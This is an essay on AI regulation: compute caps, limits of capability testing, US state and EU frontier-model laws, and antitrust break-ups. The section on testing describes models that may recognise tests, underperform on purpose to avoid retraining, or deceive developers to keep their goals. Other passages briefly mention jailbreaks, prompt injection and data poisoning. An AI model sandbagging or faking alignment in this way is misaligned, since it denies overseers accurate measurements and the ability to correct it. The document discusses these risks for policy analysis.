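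These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3x figure covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. MIRI's figure includes reasoning training and measures how quickly developers match an ability that another developer has already reached. Newer models may also have had more practice on benchmark-style questions, which would make them look more efficient than they are. Even so, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Epoch paper, agreed in an online discussion that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

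The catch-up rate is probably more relevant to a cap, because it indicates when a known dangerous ability will fit under the limit. But MIRI's rate may not continue under a worldwide cap. Small models catch up quickly partly because developers can use larger models to train them, and under such a cap nobody could legally train new models above the limit. Developers could still use existing larger models, but the gains from doing so should eventually shrink. If only one country had a cap, its developers could keep using more capable foreign models to train their own.

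Efficiency gains also appear to be smaller for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a gain of about 3,360x over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000x. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain might have been only 20x. At 2023 levels of compute, most of the gain came from a single change, the switch to the transformer. A cap might therefore hold fairly well for years and then fail suddenly when someone finds a better design.

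### What tests of ability can miss

A regulator could test for dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on a proxy. But tests can confirm that a model has an ability more easily than they can rule it out. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, testers learn only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that much time to think. GPT-4o's science score would have poorly predicted what the same model could do after a little reasoning training.

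Testers can narrow this gap by giving the model good tools, plenty of computation and some extra training on the task. This makes tests slower and more expensive, and someone may still find a better method after the model's release. Regulators could therefore set the limit some way below the dangerous level, though this would also stop some safe models.

Capability is harder to measure if a model can recognise a test. The model might behave well during the test and differently in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose if a high score would lead to retraining or a ban. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments in which advanced models seemed to deceive their developers to keep their original goals, though researchers disagree about whether models would do so outside an experiment. If they would, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

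Testers could make their tests more like real work and check the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. They could also train the model to succeed at the dangerous task, which should make it harder for the model to hold back. These methods make a hidden ability less likely to escape notice but can't rule one out. They also require close access to the model, and the training deliberately produces a version that is better at something dangerous.

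Developers, too, may have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if a law applies only once someone finds one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially damaging because the public now depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. A law can reduce the problem by requiring tests regardless of what the company expects to find and by letting outsiders run them.

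But outside testers may not be able to publish what they see. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. A government inspector could have a legal right to see everything, but the public would still have to trust the inspector.

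Even if the tests work and a regulator finds a dangerous ability, the developer may be unable to remove it without damaging useful ones. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares trying to do so to training an AI to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. A system that could persuade almost anyone of anything would need a detailed understanding of people, which it could also use for other purposes.

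This argument is most convincing for broad skills such as planning and persuasion, and weaker when the danger depends on particular facts. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps non-public data on biological threats out of its most powerful model. That model would be less dangerous by itself, but the developer might also own a weaker model that has the data, and the two together could be dangerous. A regulator would therefore need to test models in combination, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

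### Why perplexity scores are hard to compare

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed basing common limits on perplexity, but perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies split text into tokens differently.

Suppose two models each give the same 12-character passage a probability of 1/64. The first model divides the passage into three tokens, so its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The second divides it into six tokens, so its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The second model looks twice as good, although both predicted the passage equally well. If the industry set a minimum perplexity of 3, only the second model would break the limit.

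Scoring models by character instead of by token is a simple solution to this part of the problem. A probability of 1/64 is equivalent to 6 bits, so both models would score 0.5 bits per character. The companies would also need to use the same texts, since a model might be better at predicting computer code than news articles. They would have to keep those texts secret, because a model that had seen them in training would get an unusually good score. An independent body could hold the texts and run the test, but it would need access to the probabilities that each company's model assigns.

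Even with standard scoring, a perplexity limit would still have the problem that o1 exposed. It would adjust for better pretraining algorithms but miss many of the same later improvements as a compute cap. Perplexity is a form of cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error that Caputo says falls reliably as developers add data and compute to pretraining. Reasoning training aims at correct answers instead, and may make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Tools and extra thinking time don't change the score at all.

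A broad index of benchmark results, like the one Ho and colleagues built, would capture more of those improvements. In simulations, their method usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so a regulator would need other evidence before ordering a halt. A single index can also hide a model's unusual strength in one area. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and worse at some image tasks.

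### Moving the limit

The simplest remedy for a loosening compute cap is to lower it on a schedule. Maldonado notes that the EU can already amend its threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires only an annual reassessment. A falling cap could work for a few years if regulators chose roughly the right rate. But suppose they divided the cap by 3 each year while efficiency improved 20-fold. After two years, the cap would allow about 44 times as much effective compute as they intended. If they instead divided it by 20 each year while efficiency improved 3-fold, the cap would be about 44 times too strict.

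A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because more people own enough hardware to exceed it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives a range of 3x to 60x for yearly efficiency gains, points out that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one, limits on compute would probably become unworkable. Lowering the cap also does nothing about distillation or reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI thinks regular updates to the cap could have dealt with better pretraining, but probably can't deal with changes in the whole method of training.

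Maldonado instead wants legal thresholds to change as the most advanced models do. No model on the market originally exceeded the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California, New York and Illinois, but Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She argues that a definition based on current capabilities would keep regulators focused on the few most advanced models. EU law already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

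A threshold set relative to the largest training run works well for deciding which models to examine first, but it can't hold capability down. If the threshold were always one-tenth of the largest run, and the largest run grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise 25-fold in two years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a model at the new threshold would have 225 times the effective compute of one at the old threshold. A model that regulators consider dangerous today could fall outside the rules because newer models used more compute.

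### Banning precursor abilities

A different approach is to ban abilities that would come before a catastrophe. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence, argues that a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction would be useless if courts could identify such a system only after the catastrophe. It suggests banning measurable precursors, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Developers would be liable for building a system with such an ability, even if they hadn't intended to and nobody had been harmed.

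The model for capability limits is nuclear arms control, which uses exact amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Exact limits would make it harder for companies to follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, as the essay says multinationals do when they avoid tax. Holding companies liable without proof of intent would also give them less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, since ignorance would be no defence. A company might still choose not to look if it thought nobody else would either.

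The analogy is weakest on measurement. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they would have to rely on tests to measure a model's ability to deceive, and all the problems with tests would apply. A precise rule can also target the wrong features. In the discussion below the essay, its author cited the US assault weapons ban as a law made workable by a list of specific models and features. One reader thought the ban had largely failed to reduce gun violence, because many of the listed features had little to do with that goal and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

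Another reader suggested starting with a deliberately broad ban and narrowing it as researchers learned more. This would reduce the risk of missing a dangerous system, but it would also stop some harmless ones, and companies would have strong reasons to oppose it. A precursor ban seems most workable for abilities that a tester can demonstrate clearly, such as a model copying itself to another computer. It is much less reliable for deception, because a model that can deceive could use that ability to pass the test.

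### Limiting the research

Governments could also try to reduce g by restricting research into better algorithms, as the draft treaty would. If this worked, a fixed cap would last much longer. A compute cap might also help by limiting the size of experiments, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds much smaller efficiency gains at small scales.

Holding capability below a limit is difficult because governments would have to control ideas as well as machines. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators could describe in advance which algorithms a law should cover, and warn that a precise description might reveal valuable secrets to foreign rivals. A vague description would leave researchers, including those trying to make AI cheaper or safer, unsure what they were allowed to study. If most progress comes from a few large discoveries, preventing most of the research might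 not be enough, because one group could undo years of enforcement by finding and sharing a successor to the transformer.

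## Should the law pick out firms or models?

If no measurement of a model reliably shows how dangerous it is, legislators could decide whom to regulate by looking at the firm instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that whether a law applies should depend mainly on the firm. They don't recommend particular duties, and say they may disagree with each other about what those should be.

### The case for covering firms

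Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. US regulators approve drugs one product at a time. This works because drug development is slow, and what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Banks provide services continuously, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Many financial rules therefore depend on features of the institution, such as its size.

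They think AI is closer to banking. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on one AI system while attackers keep looking for new ways to subvert it. A user might talk the model out of its safeguards, or text on a web page might trick an AI agent into revealing private data. Someone could also plant malicious text in the training data to make the model misbehave later. Any of these attacks could cause failures across the economy, even if the model has no catastrophic abilities of its own, so the developer has to keep watching for them after release.

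The comparison works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. An open-weight model is more like a drug, since the developer can do little about the copies after publishing the weights. For these models, the decision to release matters more than how well the firm behaves afterwards.

Some dangers don't come from any one model. Besides the theft of an algorithmic secret, Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that vets its employees so badly that an insider is able to sabotage its safety systems. Another developer might secretly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Some models are also dangerous only in combination. A regulator that examines the whole firm can consider all of these dangers.

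These examples support duties on firms more than they support a trigger based on firms. A law could apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, then regulate everything that developer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this hybrid would bring many of the same benefits, and call it a possible intermediate step. They object that it would keep the problems of measuring training compute, which is a weak proxy for capability.

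A firm-based law also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models. If the law required a safety report for each new model, a broad definition would force firms to report after every minor adjustment, while a narrow one could leave out a dangerous change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the firm report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and report separately on big decisions made in between.

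As an example, they suggest covering firms that have spent, or plan to spend, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, though a legislature could count only spending on computing power. They expect a spending test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It would also exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate on a handful of firms.

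A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, use tests of common control to treat related companies as one. Few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to disguise a frontier developer would probably be obvious.

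A law that covers large firms does not by itself cap their size or activities. A company that crosses the $1 billion spending threshold could spend $100 billion the next year, as long as it met the law's requirements. The lightest requirement Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is disclosure. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety auditors for risky decisions. The strictest option would be oversight like that of nuclear power, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. A legislature could also use the spending test to decide which firms must obey a capability limit, even a ban on superintelligence.

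### What legislators chose

The European Union chose a model-based trigger that doesn't depend on training compute alone. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's actual capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

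Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also calls for regulators to supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks. The EU's test is therefore ultimately one of capability, and training compute mostly determines who bears the burden of proof.

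California, New York and Illinois combine a model test with a firm test. California came first, enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has two steps:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

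Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments of their internal use of frontier models. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

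New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, originally covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). It replaced this spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

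New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the State Senate's text, it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, much less time than California allows.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two tests. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a safety framework and to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and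 its pay can't depend on the result.

None of these state laws limits a firm's size or a model's abilities. Each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides what to do when a model reaches them. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a firm with a weak framework could pass. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

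The state laws address some of the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan say a model-based rule would miss. A safety framework has to cover internal governance and the protection of unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it couldn't legally drop one of the framework's safeguards in secret. But the security provision mentions model weights and not algorithms, so a firm could comply while guarding a valuable algorithmic secret badly. The frameworks also apply only to frontier models, so a large firm wouldn't have to mention a dangerous system built entirely from small models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations.

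### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies each offer a general-purpose model in Europe and in all three states, and all the laws have taken effect.

The incumbent trained its model with 10^27 FLOP. It has $40 billion in annual revenue and spends $8 billion a year on AI research. The follower distilled its model from a larger one for about $6 million, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It has $50 million in revenue and publishes its weights. The start-up trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for about $300 million. It gives the model away and has no revenue, but it has raised billions from investors and spends $2 billion a year on AI research.

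| Test | Incumbent | Follower | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| EU: more than 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered unless the Commission designates the model | Covered |
| New York as first signed: a frontier model and over $100 million on training compute | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California, Illinois and New York as amended: more than 10^26 FLOP, then revenue above $500 million | All duties | No duties | Lighter duties only |

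The weakness of a revenue test is that the start-up wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or submit to an audit in Illinois, even though its model could be as dangerous as the incumbent's. If the start-up's revenue passed $500 million during 2028, it would become a large frontier developer only in 2029, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. New York's original test would have covered it from the start. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have too, because a developer can qualify under it with a large research budget instead of revenue.

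The follower would escape almost all the requirements in these laws. New York's original law counted distilled models as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million to train, which would have included the follower's model. But the law would not have covered the company itself, because it had spent far less than $100 million on training. Even if a conglomerate with $10 billion in revenue bought the follower, California's law would not count that revenue, because it adds up the revenue of affiliated companies only after one of them has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

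California's law contains useful criteria for choosing between such tests. When a state department reassesses the law's definitions each year, it has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue is simple, and outsiders can check it for companies that publish accounts. A developer can forecast its training compute, but outsiders can't easily confirm it.

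Planned spending gives early notice, but under the sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan, someone must decide which research aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A large technology company could dispute whether much of its budget counts, though this would hardly matter for the few firms that spend many times the threshold.

### Dangerous models from small or foreign developers

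A firm-based trigger works only while large firms are the main source of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about evasion. They accept that dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. California's legislators made a similar concession in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

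How soon that happens depends on how quickly cheaper models gain the same abilities. The compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 100 in 1.1 to 4.2 years, according to the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier. An ability that first took a $500 million training run would then take a run costing about $5 million, even if chips got no cheaper. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's median rate of 16x a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when Pritzker signed the Illinois law would take about 10^24 by March 2028, about two months after the first audits could begin.

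Foreign developers may be closer still, if Scher and colleagues were right in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months from catching up. New York's law does not exempt foreign companies, so it could cover a Chinese developer that offered a frontier model there. But if the developer only published the weights and had no staff or assets in the United States, the state would have little practical way to collect a fine.

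This gap matters most for misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough, not the world's best, and each year more developers will be able to build such a model. The gap matters less for loss of control, at least at first. If very capable models deceive their developers during training, the first cases will probably occur at the firms with the most capable models, which a firm-based law would already cover. Regulators could also use what they learned from those cases to prepare for the cheaper models that follow.

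A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss the follower, just as the firm test does. A lower threshold would cover it, along with many harmless models. In the example, only the EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities could cover the follower, but someone would first have to notice the model. If the weights are already public, designation can impose duties on the developer but can't recall the copies. To address this case, a legislature would have to require developers of any size to test for specific dangerous abilities before publishing a model's weights, which would be a real burden for small developers and universities.

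Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of firms could build models with a given dangerous ability, a second firm-based law with a lower threshold might cover them. If the ability spread further, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use powerful models. They warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which would probably mean using frontier models for defence. They would keep the firm-based rules even then, because the most capable models would still bring their own risks.

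The law can use firm and model triggers together. A spending test works well for choosing which companies need continuous supervision, but it is poorly suited to preventing developers it doesn't cover from releasing a dangerous model, so the law also needs a test of what the model can do.

### Approving a model or supervising a firm

Legislators who want a new regulator also have to decide what it would approve. Drug regulators approve products, while bank regulators license and supervise firms. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design and separately license the airlines that fly it.

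Two of the 2026 proposals focus on the model. Senator Cantwell's framework includes audits before release, and Anthropic's draft bill includes a power to halt a model. Under either plan, a badly run company could keep operating as long as its models passed.

The two most ambitious proposals, the Sanders-Casar bill and Jayapal's framework, resemble aviation regulation. Each would require a company to have a charter and to get federal approval for its models. Dario Amodei's plan has no charter, but it would give the government power to block unsafe models and put evaluators inside each company. Of the measures in these proposals, those evaluators are the closest to the continuous inspections at a nuclear plant.

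New York is starting to build a finance-style regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company's main owners and its contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Developers don't have to meet a safety standard to file, so the system is closer to a register than a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But the office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it could require more of developers later.

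Approving models gives the regulator a clear point at which to refuse a release. It also brings back the problem of deciding when an updated model counts as new, and the regulator would have to rely on tests that can miss hidden abilities. Supervising a firm avoids the first problem and gives the regulator more evidence than a single round of testing would. But a supervisor that only collects reports may see a danger coming and have no power to stop it. In New York, for example, the attorney general could sue for a fine if a large developer broke its own safety framework, but the Act doesn't let the state block a model for being dangerous.

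In 2026 the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't design a model to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating competing firms alike. Secret criteria for approving firms would create the same problems, and perhaps worse ones, since officials could shut down a whole company rather than delay one product.

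## Would separating or breaking up AI firms reduce the risk?

Separation tries to remove a firm's reason to misbehave by changing what it owns, whereas supervision requires a regulator to keep watching what the firm does. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) gives the example of US railways. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred them from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake, so they could no longer favour their own freight. Officials could enforce the rule by finding out who owned the goods, without judging whether a railway had treated each customer fairly.

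It is harder to say whether such a rule would make an AI catastrophe less likely, because the main proposals were mostly meant to solve other problems.

### What the proposals would change

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separating cloud computing from models and applications. A cloud company would then sell computing power much as an electricity company sells electricity, with no models of its own to favour. It could still turn customers away or overcharge some of them, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add equal-access rules requiring it to serve every customer at the same published prices. A regulator might also set the prices.

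Equal-access rules could apply without separation, but Narechania and Sitaraman think they would work less well. The regulator would have to monitor the firm's conduct, and might have to rely on complaints from customers afraid to report a supplier they depended on.

Other proposed tools would make it easier to compete. Interoperability rules would let a developer move between cloud companies, or switch an application from one firm's model to another's, at lower cost. Competitors might have to train a shared model while each kept its own data. The government could also offer a public option, a state-run service alongside the private ones, and steer chip-making subsidies towards newer firms.

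The AI Now Institute lists several forms of separation besides the two described earlier. Large technology companies might have to sell their cloud businesses, or lose the right to own data centres and energy companies. Model developers might have to stay out of other AI markets. This rule could stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT, an application built on its own models. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, would leave models and applications together for now, because developers still improve the two together.

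The Vanderbilt paper calls its plan a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 US law that separated commercial banking (taking deposits and making loans) from investment banking (issuing and trading securities). Besides splitting Alphabet and Microsoft, the plan would separate Amazon's cloud business from its retail business. The cloud business would have to give up its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nvidia would have to sell dozens of similar investments. OpenAI would leave its data centre ventures, such as Stargate, and sell its stakes in the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. SpaceX would have to undo its merger with the AI developer xAI or give up its planned data centres in space.

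Most of the harms these proposals target are commercial. Narechania and Sitaraman worry about high prices, cloud companies that copy their customers' products, and customers who can't afford to switch. AI Now worries about abuse of dominance in AI and energy, and the Vanderbilt paper addresses the risk of a financial crash. Narechania and Sitaraman come closest to discussing catastrophic risk when they warn that concentration could make critical infrastructure depend on one company and give a few firms too much political influence.

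The Vanderbilt paper also recommends know-your-customer rules, which would make cloud companies check who is renting their chips. These rules could directly help prevent misuse, but they may conflict with equal access. If the law required a cloud company to serve every customer, it would also need to let the company refuse a customer it suspected of building a weapon.

### How separation might lower the risk

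The best argument for separation as a safety measure is that it would make computing power more expensive for model developers. Cloud companies and chip designers invest in developers, which then spend much of the money on the investors' own chips and computing power. If the law banned these investments, suppliers would have less reason to subsidise developers. Facing higher costs, developers would train smaller models, which would give safety researchers and regulators more time. Separated firms might also be less likely to fail together, and each would have less political power to resist regulation.

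The subsidies are real, though nobody outside the companies knows how much they lower the price of training. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026 that included two of its suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia. The Vanderbilt paper puts 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, far too little to pay for the data centres being built. But developers' revenue has since grown very quickly. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion. A ban on supplier investment would restrain developers less as they earn more from customers.

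Even a large rise in the price of computing power might not delay developers for long. If separation raised the price by 25% and a developer's budget stayed the same, the developer's largest training run would shrink by a fifth. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so the developer would reach any given size ln(1.25)/ln(5) = 0.14 years later, or about seven weeks. If the price doubled, the delay would be about five months. Separation would have to hold back investment year after year to lower the growth rate.

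Separation could also speed up some developers. Narechania and Sitaraman expect it to increase innovation in models and applications, because cloud companies could no longer favour their own. Google might then slow down slightly, while its competitors gained better access to computing power and sped up.

Preventing a crash wouldn't necessarily slow AI either. According to the Vanderbilt paper, the largest cloud companies would stop building data centres and cut research spending if the AI bubble burst. A crash would do great economic damage and would be a bad safety policy, but it might slow AI development more than separation would.

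Separation would do little about technical points of failure. Three companies sell 63% of cloud computing, according to the Vanderbilt paper, and after a split their cloud businesses would still have that share under different owners. A hospital that ran on Google Cloud would depend on it just as much. To reduce this dependence, a government would have to divide the cloud businesses themselves or make it much easier to switch between them, as interoperability rules aim to do. Separation also wouldn't help if thousands of companies relied on a single model with a dangerous flaw.

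Separating or breaking up AI firms would do more to limit financial failure than to prevent misuse or loss of control. The largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other, so losses at one can spread to the rest. This is a risk to the economy, and it is only loosely connected to the other two risks.

The history of AT&T, once the dominant US telephone company, gives some support to the argument about political power. The government sued in 1949 to break up AT&T's network of companies, the Bell System. The Department of Defense, which considered Bell vital to national defence, lobbied hard against a break-up, and the 1956 settlement left the company whole. The department opposed a break-up again when the government brought another case in 1974. A dominant AI company that the military relied on could get similar protection.

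If separation made AI firms politically weaker, Congress might more easily pass capability limits or other safety laws. However, the separated firms could still lobby together. An independent cloud company would profit from larger training runs, as an integrated one does, so it and its customers would both have reason to oppose a compute cap.

### What happened to innovation at Bell

Economists have measured how the antitrust cases against Bell affected the pace of innovation. Before the break-up, Bell controlled more than 85% of local telephone service and, through its subsidiary Western Electric, 82% of the telephone equipment market. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Competitors complained that Bell used its control of local lines to shut them out of the markets for equipment and long-distance calls.

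The 1956 settlement, called a consent decree, made Bell license all its existing patents without charge and barred it from any business outside telecommunications. It covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents that Bell didn't own. Over five years, the decree increased citations of Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, old companies.

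None of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the government was trying to open up. Competitors could now use Bell's inventions, but Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also find a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications.

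The ban on other businesses led Bell to move more of its research into telecommunications, the one field it had left. A law keeping AI developers out of other markets, which AI Now suggests, might likewise lead them to put more of their effort into building better models.

The actual break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. It separated Bell's local telephone companies from the rest of the business and reorganised them into seven regional firms. These had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines, and they could not make equipment. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimated the effect on patents by American inventors with a method called difference-in-differences:

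effect = (change in patents in Bell's fields) − (change in patents in similar fields where Bell was not active)

The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups, such as a general rise in patenting. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the break-up increased patents in Bell's fields by 19% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0% to 31.1%. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year from 1982 to 1990. Bell itself patented about 24% less but produced as many highly cited patents as before.

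Inventors also tried a wider range of ideas. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7% relative to the comparison fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase in oil-related patents, of 14.9%, after the 1911 break-up of the oil company Standard Oil. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but research spending in telecommunications rose as well.

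Most economists see this as a success, but it is a warning to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe. At the lowest estimate discussed earlier, algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. If, purely as an illustration, a break-up raised the rate of algorithmic progress by 19%, they would become about 3.7 times (3^1.19) as efficient each year. After two years, a fixed compute cap would then allow about 14 times the original effective compute instead of 9.

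More variety could produce ideas that make AI safer or easier to monitor, and systems built in different ways are less likely to share the same flaw. But a wider search also raises the chance that someone finds a successor to the transformer that could make a compute cap ineffective.

Monopolies sometimes hold technology back. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but Bell kept it from the public because it feared people would make fewer calls, according to *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023). A dominant AI company might also delay a product that threatened its existing business. Such delays would be an unreliable safeguard, because the company would be protecting its profits and could still use the technology internally.

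The result may not carry over to AI. Bell's break-up combined separation with equal access and a ban on making equipment, so we can't attribute the 19% to separation alone. Watzinger and Schnitzer also leave open whether the case is a model for today's technology companies. They expect similar gains only where a firm controls something essential to its competitors, uses that control to exclude them, and has competitors ready to enter the market.

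### Is there a monopoly to break up?

Goldstein and Salib think the market for AI models has no such problem. They are replying mainly to Narechania and Sitaraman, who argue that parts of the AI industry tend towards monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI may seem to be a natural monopoly, because training a leading model is very expensive and answering one more question is cheap. A second developer would have to pay for training again.

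Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for its users, against 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. A market that size can support several developers.

Copying a frontier model is also much cheaper than developing one first. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research that made V3 possible, but Goldstein and Salib point out that other developers can now use the results of that research. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so the first company to build a line couldn't keep competitors out for long.

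The other common argument for monopoly is that a popular model collects more data from its users, which makes it better and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less now that developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, on problems they prepare themselves. They also point out that Google invented the transformer and had plenty of money and computing power, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

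Goldstein and Salib make a good argument against treating model developers as natural monopolies, but it doesn't refute the case for separating cloud companies. They deliberately leave out vertical integration, where one firm owns several layers of the industry, and they accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models. Someone could agree with them about models and still think Amazon, Microsoft and Google control too much computing power.

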